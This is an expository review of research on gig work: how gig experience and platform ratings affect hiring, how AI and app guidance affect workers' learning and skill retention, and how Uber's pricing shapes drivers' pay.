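An applicant with an Arabic-sounding name would send nearly ten applications for each reply, whatever his work history. Even with a job, he heard back less often than an unemployed applicant with a Swedish-sounding name. The evidence that an ordinary job helped the two groups differently is fairly strong, but the corresponding difference for app work could be due to chance. Earlier that year, an official at the Swedish public employment service had predicted that gig work would help young people and newly arrived immigrants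 build a résumé that leads to a permanent job. The experiment offers some support for the prediction about young people and none for the one about immigrants. However, these applicants all had Swedish schooling and spoke fluent Swedish, so the results may not apply to new arrivals.

Hensvik and Adermon suggest that some employers may think so poorly of applicants with Arabic-sounding names that no entry-level job changes their minds. Alternatively, recruiters may know that such applicants struggle to find work, and so penalize them less for a period of unemployment. Either explanation would produce three nearly equal callback rates, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

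### Why app work might count for less than a mail round

The two delivery jobs involved much the same work, cycling alone around a city, and both called for fitness and local knowledge. But the app required only that riders be at least 18 and have a smartphone, a bicycle and an identification number. The mail company typically also required a high school diploma, a driving licence, fluent Swedish and an extract from the police register. A recruiter who sees the mail job on a CV therefore learns that another employer has already checked and hired the applicant.

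App work carries less of that information, and some recruiters may assume that the applicant had no better choice. They may also suspect irregular hours, since the CVs didn't list hours, or expect that work done alone will be hard to verify. Hensvik and Adermon could not establish which of these mattered, because employers do not explain why they ignore an application.

If weak screening is the reason, automated sorting could in principle provide the missing evidence of reliability, since platforms record every courier's completed orders and punctual deliveries. The Swedish experiment could not test whether employers would value such a record, because the food-delivery company on the CVs had no system for customers to rate couriers. Its results therefore apply to gig work in general, and not to whether a highly ranked courier would hear back more often than a poorly ranked one.

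### Ride-hailing experience and driving jobs

Employers might value gig experience most when the new job uses the same skill. Li, Dillahunt and Rosenblat (2019), in *Does Driving as a Form of "Gig Work" Mitigate … Long-Term Unemployment Effects?*, tested this by sending 1,006 fictitious applications for full-time driving jobs around one American city. All the applicants were high school graduates whose last ordinary job had ended in March 2018. Each employer received two résumés, one with an 8-to-12-month employment gap and one that filled the gap with driving for a major ride-hailing company.

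Employers replied to 13.1 percent of the résumés with a gap and 10.1 percent of those with ride-hailing experience. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error, from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1, makes a large benefit unlikely. Ride-hailing résumés got fewer replies than those with a gap among both women (8.2 versus 12.3 percent) and men (12.1 versus 13.9 percent), though neither difference was statistically significant. A small gain would be consistent with both these results and the Swedish ones. Ride-hailing did little for applicants even in the occupation where their skill should transfer most easily, perhaps because employers assumed that anyone applying for a driving job could drive.

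Li and colleagues offer another explanation. An employer may expect a ride-hailing driver to quit, because a driver who dislikes the new job can go back to the app. A better outside option raises a worker's pay in the bargaining model, but it could hurt the worker at the application stage by making an employer less willing to spend time on an interview.

Researchers cannot tell from callbacks whether employers have that worry or a low opinion of the applicant. Kessler, Low and Sullivan developed a method to separate the two, in which employers rate hypothetical candidates on how much they want to hire each one and how likely they think that person is to accept. Employers have a reason to answer honestly because the researchers use their ratings to recommend real candidates. Researchers could test the explanation directly by also asking employers how long they expect each candidate to stay.

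The comparison with unemployment has a further weakness, because people have gaps in their CVs for different reasons. *Not a Lucky Break?* (D'hert, Lippens and Baert, 2024) reports an experiment in which recruiters rated fictitious applicants who had been out of work for various reasons, and ranked those who had taken time off for training highest. A courier job may thus look better than an unexplained gap but worse than a year at college. A comparison with unexplained unemployment is therefore of limited use to a laid-off receptionist choosing between delivering meals and retraining.

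Freelancers may face a related difficulty. *Unclear Signals, Uncertain Prospects* (Mai, 2020) examined the labour-market consequences of freelancing, and its title suggests that part of the problem is that employers are unsure how to interpret a spell of freelancing. Employers who are unsure have reason to welcome good references, whereas those convinced that freelancers do poor work may ignore them. A portable reputation would therefore help most where uncertainty holds employers back.

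### Giving newcomers a first rating

Employers on freelance sites can see a worker's record, so the problem shifts to workers who do not have one yet. To study this, Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and then posted a public evaluation of each, detailed for some and coarse for others. Because selection was random, the hired and unhired workers should have been equally able on average, so later differences between them show the effect of the job and its evaluation.

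Getting hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did receiving a detailed evaluation instead of a coarse one. Workers in both evaluation groups had done the same kind of job for the same employer, so they should have gained equal skill. The better results of those with detailed evaluations must therefore have come from what other employers could now read about them, rather than from what they had learned on the job.

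*Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) cites Pallais's experiment and later research as showing that public reviews raise the hiring chances and future earnings of people who perform well, and keep those who perform badly from getting more work. This fits the theory of talent discovery, which also predicts that employers will try too few newcomers. Pallais concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost.

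Pallais paid for these trials with research money. Newcomers can also try to get a trial by offering to work for less, and Ahmed and colleagues measured how well that works. They applied for 703 data-entry jobs on a large freelance site, using two profiles with no job history and two with a history they had built up on the site. In each pair, one applicant bid the full budget the employer had posted and the other bid 80 percent of it.

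At full price, newcomers received callbacks on 3.4 percent of applications and veterans on 5.3 percent. Asking for 20 percent less raised the newcomers' rate by 54 percent, to about 5.3 percent, and the veterans' by only 16 percent. A work record was thus worth about as much as a 20 percent discount, or $10 on a $50 job, in getting an employer's attention. Employers with high ratings of their own responded more favourably to discounted newcomers than those with low ratings, so the discount did not attract mainly bad employers.

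Yet few newcomers ask for less than the budget. In 2,332 real applications for data-entry jobs, only 17 percent of the inexperienced applicants did. Many feared that a low price would suggest poor work, and many did not know how good they were compared with other newcomers. Ahmed and colleagues hired 481 inexperienced freelancers from 37 low- and middle-income countries for a test task, told some of them how they had done, and later invited all of them to apply for a better-paid job. Some of the invitations also said that the employer would not judge quality by price.

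Without either kind of information, 5.5 percent offered a discount. The added sentence raised the share to 20.5 percent, with increases among both strong and weak performers. Feedback on the test task raised it to 14.4 percent, and only strong performers responded. The response to feedback is more useful because the people who can earn a good review benefit most from one.

Freelancers could learn the value of discounts on their own, but slowly. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a worker with moderately pessimistic beliefs who learns perfectly from every reply. This worker would need about 200 applications and $270 in application fees, a quarter of a year's income in a low-income country. The researchers also estimate from callback rates, not observed earnings, that a newcomer who always offers a discount would earn twice as much on the site in the first year as one who always asks for the full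 budget. This suggests that getting started costs less than many newcomers think, provided they can afford to take low-paid jobs for a while.

Employers can learn from a certificate some of what they learn from a work record. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* found that a voluntary skills certificate on an online freelance site raised workers' earnings. Certified workers won higher-value projects but not a greater number of them, and their productivity had not increased, so the gain came from employers feeling surer about them. Experienced workers gained less, presumably because employers had already learned much of the same information from their records. Ahmed and colleagues think such certificates are of limited help to newcomers.

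### How much of the advantage comes from the software

Reviews can affect a freelancer's chances through software as well as through employers' judgement. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Freelancer.com, a large marketplace, automatically ranks the bids for each job by the number and quality of each worker's reviews, and shows them to employers in that order. A first good review therefore moves a worker up the list and gives an employer who reads that far a reason to choose them. A newcomer may lose a job to people whose bids the employer saw first.

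When researchers apply for real jobs on a platform, their results combine employers' judgments with the effects of the platform's ranking. To separate the two, they have to show employers the profiles directly. Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, using the method of Kessler and colleagues on one of Europe's largest freelance platforms. Recruiters each evaluated 25 invented profiles with randomly chosen ratings, experience, education, demographic traits and prices, and no ranking program had put the best-reviewed people on top.

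Recruiters still preferred workers with better reputations and more experience, so the advantage of a good record does not depend on ranking software alone. They gave no extra credit for a degree or past work at prestigious companies. At least on that platform, a freelancer's record seems to do part of what a diploma does elsewhere.

But freelancers who predicted the recruiters' evaluations greatly overestimated the value of reputation and experience. They also underestimated how much a high price puts recruiters off, which fits the reluctance of Ahmed's newcomers to offer discounts. Some of their estimates of what recruiters would pay for a characteristic were off by more than €1,000 a month. Freelancers who overvalued their own strengths tended to ask for more, win fewer jobs and earn less. The same beliefs could lead a freelancer to put too much effort into protecting a score, and to accept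 jobs that aren't worth the effort just to get another review.

Taken together, the experiments make a good case that ratings help workers get started on freelance sites, but a weak one that ratings help them find work elsewhere. Pallais's evaluations and the histories that Ahmed and colleagues built were visible to other employers on the same site. None of these researchers sent a platform rating to a conventional employer, such as a restaurant or an office. It therefore remains unclear whether ratings improve workers' options outside the platform, but an experiment could test this by sending such employers otherwise similar CVs and adding a verified score to half of them.

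### What happens after the callback

Hensvik and Adermon turned down every interview immediately to save employers time, so they could not learn whether a recruiter who replied would have made an offer, or on what terms. Minimum wages largely determine young workers' entry-level pay in Sweden, so the app courier and the mail carrier might well have started on the same pay. Any difference between them would then come later, for instance if a manager promoted the former mail carrier sooner, and no correspondence experiment can observe that.

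Experiments with real job seekers can follow them beyond the application. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) covers 480,948 people in an online labour market, some of whom received software help with the writing in their résumés. Its data include who was hired and how employers assessed them afterwards. Researchers can therefore check whether the employers who hired more people were disappointed in them, but not how those people were doing five years later. The economist Emilie Jackson looked at longer periods and found that gig work at first softened the loss of income after a layoff, but access to it was associated with lower earnings two to four years later.

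Correspondence experiments also leave out most of the ways people find work. The Swedish applications went to about 12 percent of the suitable advertisements on the country's largest job board, because many employers accepted applications only through their own websites. Word of mouth and personal contacts have traditionally filled more than half of all vacancies, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. A kitchen assistant works beside people who may later run their own kitchens and remember who was reliable, whereas a courier spends a few seconds with each customer and may never meet a manager. If gig work leads to fewer referrals, counting replies to CVs would not show it.

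## Trials of software guidance: what workers learn and retain

Gig workers seldom have a colleague beside them to learn from, so they get much of their help on the job from the app. It may show a courier the fastest road or a grocery shopper the right aisle. This guidance can change how much more an experienced worker produces than a beginner, and so how much experience raises pay, even though it isn't automated sorting.

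### Output, learning and retention

A tool can make people faster without making them better at the work. Suppose a new grocery shopper working without help takes 35 minutes to fill her first order and 30 minutes to fill her fiftieth. With a map on her phone, she would take 32 minutes for the first and 29 for the fiftieth. If the company then took the map away, she would take 33.

The map raises her output, since she is faster with it on both the first order and the fiftieth. It also slows her learning, because 50 orders of practice save her 3 minutes instead of 5. Her 33 minutes without the map measure skill retention, which is whether workers can still do a task well after time away from it or without the software that helped them. A study can correctly conclude that she learned something if it compares those 33 minutes with her first day, or that the map held her back if it compares them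 with the times of shoppers who never had one.

### A map for Instacart shoppers

Instacart is a grocery-delivery company whose gig workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders from supermarket shelves. Instacart explains in a message to shoppers that tapping an item on the list shows its location on a map of the store. This saves searching and helps shoppers tell whether an item is out of stock or just hard to find. The tool also has a routing option, which shoppers turn on by calibrating their phones at the start of a trip.

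Knight (who works for Instacart), Mitrofanov and Netessine, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, tested this technology in a randomized trial that compared shoppers who had access to the tool with shoppers who did not. Nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 American stores took part, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Before the trial, the two groups' average picking times differed by less than 1 percent.

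Access to the routing tool made picking 3.3 percent faster, saving about a minute per trip, and cut the refund rate by 3.8 percent. Shoppers with access also did 3.2 percent more work on the platform. Use was optional, so the effect of using the tool may be larger. When shoppers with access turned routing on, their trips were about 93 seconds shorter than comparable trips without it. But they chose when to turn it on, so Knight and colleagues treat that figure as suggestive.

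The effect varied widely with experience, which the researchers measured by counting a shopper's earlier trips in the same store. It also varied with the order's complexity and how busy the shopper was.

| Shoppers or trips | Change in picking time with the tool |
|---|---|
| Less experience of the store | 23 seconds slower |
| More experience of the store | 134 seconds faster |
| Items from fewer product categories | 35 seconds faster |
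| Items from more product categories | 88 seconds faster |
| Lighter workload | 34 seconds faster |
| Heavier workload | 105 seconds faster |

The tool slowed less experienced shoppers without clearly improving their refund rate, so it widened the gap in speed between beginners and veterans. Assuming that each earlier trip makes a shopper faster by the same amount, the researchers estimate that someone with 100 earlier trips in a store fills a simple order about 2.4 minutes faster than a newcomer when neither has the tool, and about 3.5 minutes faster when both have it. For complex orders, the lead grows from 4.2 minutes to 6.1.

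Knight's explanation is that workers need experience to know when to trust a recommendation and when to rely on their own judgment. According to INFORMS, less experienced shoppers relied on the system more but did not consistently do better. The trial cannot confirm Knight's explanation, because only access to the tool was randomized. Experienced shoppers had chosen to keep working in a store, and they may also be more comfortable with the app.

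The results were different when the researchers grouped shoppers by skill. They measured skill by performance before the trial, so a shopper who had made many trips could still count as lower-skilled. The tool cut picking time by about 3.3 percent for lower-skilled shoppers and 2 percent for the others. With the tool, lower-skilled shoppers still took about 40 percent longer than the others, compared with about 42 percent without it. Most of the gap in speed therefore remained, although *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* describes the tool as helping lower-skilled shoppers bridge the gap. These shoppers also needed experience to get the full benefit.

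### What a smaller gap would do to veterans' pay

In the replaceability bargain, halving the output gap between veterans and beginners would halve the veterans' premium, as long as beginners remained plentiful. Instacart's map widened the speed gap between new and experienced shoppers, so the theory gives no reason to expect the veterans' premium to shrink. The theory does predict a smaller premium for skill, but a fall in the skill gap from 42 to 40 percent would barely affect pay.

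Actual pay also depends on the platform's rules. Shoppers paid by the order earn more per hour when they finish sooner, if another order is waiting. A platform that sets pay partly by estimated time, as DoorDash does, could lower its offers once the average trip became shorter. Beginners, who would take longer with the tool, would then also receive less for each order.

The map may also have made veterans easier to replace in a way that picking times don't measure. Shoppers with access to the map were 32.5 percent more likely to work in more than one store. They can choose from more orders, but Instacart also has more people who can work in each store. A shopper whose advantage is knowing one supermarket well may therefore face more competition there.

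### Suggested replies in a call centre

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that beginners gained most from a different kind of guidance. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered chats for a large business-software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the agents who got it first may have differed from the rest.

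The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

Technical failures sometimes cut off the suggestions without warning, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see what agents could do unaided. During outages, agents still resolved issues faster than they had before the tool arrived. The gain was larger among those who had used the tool longer and followed its suggestions more closely. Lower-skilled agents also began to write more like higher-skilled ones, which suggests they picked up some of the tool's wording.

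Agents' performance during the outages is good evidence that they learned something. But agents also improve with ordinary practice, so comparing them with their own performance before the tool is a weaker test than comparing them with equally experienced agents who never had it. Practice alone would not explain why agents who followed the suggestions closely gained more, although they may have been keener learners to begin with. The outages were also too brief to test whether the skill would last for months without the tool.

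Beginners may have gained more here than at Instacart partly because a suggested reply completes more of the task. The agent can send it unchanged, whereas a shopper with a map must still find the product on the shelf or choose a substitute. But maps don't always help experienced workers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of a tool that directed taxi drivers to streets with more customers. It cut drivers' search time by 5 percent, and the least experienced drivers benefited most.

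The software found patterns in the chats of the best agents and passed them on to beginners, and a gig platform with records of its best workers could do the same. The effect on pay is harder to apply to gig work. The researchers had no data on wages, and an employer may keep paying its senior staff the same salary even when beginners have caught up, whereas a platform can offer a lower price for the next task. Newer agents also became less likely to quit once they had the assistant, so the company had longer to benefit from what they learned. A platform that many workers leave within a year would benefit less.

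### When the software does the thinking

Laboratory experiments can measure learning more directly, by giving everyone the same test without help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) hired 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone received a flat $150 and was told to finish as fast as possible, so the incentives were closer to those of gig work than to those of a classroom. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

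The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the group without AI how the library worked.

Some people who used the assistant still learned a good deal. The groups that left the coding or debugging to it averaged 24 to 39 percent on the quiz, while those that asked for explanations averaged 65 to 86 percent. However, each group had only two to seven people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been the ones who wanted to learn.

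Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone solved three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three, while the others solved 74 percent. This gap overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped some weak participants pass that check. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the help began, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, which was still too large to be easily explained by chance.

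In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification. People who had the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for the group that never had it. Choosing not to use the assistant is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Differences in ability or motivation may also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, although the groups' scores did not differ significantly before the help began.

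The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The helped students scored 89 percent on the coding tasks and the others 69 percent, but right afterwards only 48 percent of the helped students could accurately recall a line of the code, against 85 percent of the others. Remembering a line is a narrow test, since a programmer can look it up, but the result does suggest that many of the helped students had paid little attention to what they were submitting.

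Other experiments found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the gains from AI persisted after the researchers removed it, with modest improvements among less educated participants. The researchers avoid calling this learning because they tested participants immediately afterward and did not give them a new task that used the same skills. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners from after-school coding and technology camps worked faster with a code generator and did no worse when they later worked without it.

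On balance, people seem to learn less when they take a finished answer from software than when they use its help to work something out. This could be a particular problem in gig work, where workers are often paid by the task for the finished answer. A freelancer who spends an extra 20 minutes understanding suggested code gives up 20 minutes of paid time, and recovers it only if similar jobs come along later.

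How much this matters over a career depends on what happens after months of use, but most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is scarce because controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of how millions of people use AI do not show what they learned.

### Doctors after months of AI help

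The best-known evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the bowel. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such a tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies performed without the tool. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

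After the tool arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, so doctors could not keep the easy cases for themselves. But the comparison with the months before was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

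Detection fell most in centres that had started with higher rates. Budzyń and colleagues were surprised by this and took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but chance is a simpler explanation. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower one in the next, whatever equipment it uses.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the same decline. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors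 rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after AI were almost the same, so the tool seems to have helped them find more polyps without teaching them much.

The trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced doctors took about two years to complete them, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm caused by the tool.

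Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the best doctors kept improving. The title of an editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, gives the optimistic reading, but three years of practice could also explain these results.

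The difference in timing would matter for gig workers too. A shopper who works for two apps, only one of which has a map, is like the Polish doctors. One who leaves Instacart for a warehouse job is more like the Norwegians, and may have time to relearn what the map had made unnecessary.

### What gig workers retain

Grocery picking appears to be the only kind of gig work in which a randomized experiment has measured skill retention. Kim, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Worker Learning*, compared Instacart shoppers with and without access to AI tools, and observed them after access ended. As in the navigation trial, the tools made picking faster and reduced refunds. But shoppers improved less from repeated trips while they had the tools, perhaps because they had fewer chances to solve problems on their own.

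When access ended, these shoppers' productivity dropped at first, but they then learned faster. Kim and colleagues think this may allow them to close the gap, and take it as a sign that such tools could support deeper learning if carefully managed. The faster learning may also be ordinary catching up, since someone who has yet to learn where things are can improve quickly at first. The tools interfered less with learning among shoppers who had more experience before the experiment, and those shoppers also learned more once the tools were gone.

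This result is less encouraging than the one from the call-centre outages, when agents did better than they had before they got the tool. Both results can be right, as both comparisons were for the shopper who needed 33 minutes. The difference may also come from the tools, since an agent can see from a suggested reply what a good answer looks like, while a shopper can follow a map without remembering the route.

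A company may want to preserve its workers' skills in case the software fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models which workers' skills a profit-maximizing firm would maintain through practice when AI is improving and workers can leave. A platform with high turnover has less reason than most firms to invest in this practice, and if the map stops working for an afternoon, the main effect is slower orders.

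How much workers lose by learning less depends on what they would have learned. An Instacart shopper who never learns where a supermarket keeps its tahini loses some speed on the app. That knowledge would also help in a job at the supermarket or with another grocery app, but it adds little to pay in most other jobs. Finding errors in code is a general skill that many employers pay for, so a freelance programmer who never learns it could earn less for years. The evidence on that risk comes from short experiments that did not follow programmers into their next jobs.

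## Ride-hailing records: pay, experience and the platform's share

Ride-hailing companies log every trip a driver makes and every minute spent waiting for the next one, so their records are well suited to measuring how pay changes with experience. During the years that researchers have studied, Uber, the largest of these companies, stopped paying drivers by a fixed formula and began setting a separate amount for each trip. Outside researchers dispute Uber's figures for how much of the fare it keeps.

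### What experience was worth under a fixed formula

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018) analysed Uber's records of 1.87 million American drivers between January 2015 and March 2017. One of the five economists who wrote it worked for Uber. The Review of Economic Studies published the paper in 2021. In Chicago in 2017, a driver earned $1.70 per trip plus 20 cents a minute and 95 cents a mile. When cars were scarce, Uber multiplied these amounts by a "surge" factor. The formula was the same for every driver and did not reward length of service, so experienced drivers could earn more per hour only by working differently.

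Experienced drivers in Chicago earned more per hour. Compared with drivers in their first 100 trips, those who had completed 100 to 500 made about 5 percent more, and those with 500 to 1,000 made about 8 percent more. The premium reached 10 percent after 1,000 trips and 14 percent after 2,500. Hourly pay here means earnings before deducting fuel, wear on the car or Uber's fee, divided by all the time a driver had the app on, including waiting.

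Knowing where to drive accounted for more than a third of the premium. When the economists compared drivers working in the same parts of the city, the pay gap between veterans and beginners shrank from 14 to 9 percent. Comparing drivers at the same hour of the week made almost no difference. Veterans were also better at choosing which requests to reject. Beginners earned about 10 percent less in an hour when they rejected a request than in a similar hour without a rejection, while drivers past 2,500 trips earned about 4 percent less. After the economists accounted for all these differences, veterans still earned 6 or 7 percent more than beginners. Some of that gap may come from drivers running the app of Lyft, Uber's main American rival, alongside Uber's, which Uber's records do not capture.

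Per-trip averages from early 2017 give an idea of what drivers were learning. Men with fewer than 100 trips waited 9.1 minutes for a request and then drove 0.64 miles to reach the passenger. Men with 1,400 to 1,500 trips waited 8.3 minutes and drove 0.49 miles. Women improved in much the same way.

Cook and colleagues checked whether the premium came just from low earners dropping out by redrawing the curve using only drivers who had completed at least 1,000 trips, and then only those who had stayed for six months. Both curves looked nearly identical to the original, so most of the rise seems to come from learning.

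Few drivers stayed long enough to earn the full 14 percent premium, which took 2,500 trips. The average driver completed about 30 trips a week and would have needed about 84 weeks to reach that total, but 68 percent of new drivers had stopped within six months. At that pace, a driver would have made just under 800 trips after six months and earned about 8 percent more than a beginner. On average gross pay of $21 an hour, the full premium is worth about $3 an hour. Drivers could also use some of their experience when driving for Lyft, but few other employers would pay for knowledge of where to wait for passengers in Chicago.

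### Experience and the gender gap

Men earned about 7 percent more an hour than women nationwide, and 3.6 percent more in the Chicago data, although the matching software did not use gender and nobody negotiated pay. Driving speed explained 48 percent of the Chicago gap, because faster drivers can start their next trip sooner. Experience explained 36 percent and location 28 percent. Women chose to drive at slightly better-paid times, which offset 7 percent of the gap. These shares come from correlations, so they do not show how far the gap would close if, for example, women had as much experience as men.

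Women learned as much from each trip as men did, but they made fewer trips. At each group's average weekly rate, a man reached 1,000 trips in about 32 weeks and a woman in about 46. Within six months, 76.5 percent of women had stopped driving, compared with 65 percent of men. Cook and colleagues attribute the gap to preferences, by which they mean the choices people make under whatever constraints they face. A mother who can drive only during school hours would count as preferring fewer trips. She would fall behind in pay, even in a job without promotions, because she would gain experience more slowly.

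### Two prices for one trip

When a platform keeps a fixed percentage of the fare, the driver shares in any increase. Uber's commission in Britain was 20 percent and later 25 percent. At 25 percent, a driver received £15 from a £20 fare and £22.50 from a £30 fare, so drivers could earn more by learning where passengers paid higher fares.

Uber ended this link between fares and pay in stages. According to Cook and colleagues, it stopped tying passengers' fares directly to drivers' pay in the United States in the summer of 2016, but continued to pay drivers by time and distance. The change was controversial by May 2017, when Fortune published Morris's *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers*. In 2022, Uber began setting American drivers' pay trip by trip as well. It introduced a similar system, "dynamic pricing", in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the United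 Kingdom by that summer.

Each trip now has one price for the passenger and another for the driver, and the two can change independently. Uber's software sets them using the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors the company does not disclose. If a passenger's price rises from £20 to £30, the driver's offer might rise only from £15 to £17, which would increase Uber's share of the fare from 25 to 43 percent. The driver sees the offer before accepting the trip, but not the passenger's price.

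The economist David Weil (2026), a former head of the US agency that enforces labour standards, was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts when it sued Uber and Lyft over whether their drivers were employees. He had access to company data that the state had obtained over several years. Weil says the companies base fares on what passengers are willing to pay, and set drivers' pay at the minimum that will bring out enough drivers. The difference is the company's margin, which it can now control on every ride.

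Drivers earn nothing between trips, so having more of them on the road costs Uber and Lyft almost nothing. Each driver has 15 seconds to accept an offer, and with more drivers on the road, someone nearby is more likely to accept a low one. In terms of the replaceability bargain, the companies can replace a driver who holds out for a better fare at almost no cost, however skilled that driver is.

Weil saw better data than almost any outside researcher, but testified for one side. The case settled in June 2024 without a ruling on the drivers' status. Weil's article uses only information already on the public record and includes no pay figures from the company data. It helps explain how the system works, but cannot show how much drivers lost or whether experienced drivers lost more than beginners.

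### Whether the offers are personal

Weil writes that the companies "calculate each driver's momentary willingness to work", which is close to Dubal's argument about personalised pay. Dubal calls the result "gamblification" because drivers cannot know what they will earn in the next hour, and argues that it undermines people's chances of getting ahead through work.

Uber has denied personalizing drivers' fares. Its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) also denies personalizing passengers' prices, but does not say whether a driver's past behaviour affects the offers they receive. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour.

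Both statements could be true. Suppose two trips each take 20 minutes, and one would pay any driver £9 while the other would pay any driver £12. If one driver's history shows that they usually accept £9, the software can send them the £9 trip and save the £12 trip for someone more selective. The two drivers would earn different amounts because of their histories, even though Uber had not personalized either fare. Researchers therefore need to know which trips each driver was offered, as well as what each trip paid.

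Offers to drivers are hard to compare, as a dispute about passengers' fares shows. In 2026, Consumer Reports had volunteers request fares for the same journeys at about the same time. On 30 test routes, the median difference between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4 percent. Uber replied that demand and driver availability can change within seconds, so requests made a few moments apart are for different trips. A test of drivers' offers would face the same objection unless it used exact times from the company's own records.

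In September 2026, a collective action in Amsterdam made allegations about Uber's treatment of drivers, which Uber denies. Until a court has examined the evidence, researchers cannot rely on these claims about how the system works as data.

### Before and after dynamic pricing in Britain

The largest independent study of the change uses records that drivers obtained themselves. European and British data-protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers make such requests. They assembled records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers from 2016 to 2024, and chose what to measure partly in discussion with drivers.

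| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay for time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus driver pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Pay fell by 14 percent from the year before the change to the year after if working time includes waiting for a request, as an employment tribunal defined it. It fell by only 3 percent on Uber's definition, which excludes waiting. Both figures are adjusted for inflation but not for the driver's costs.

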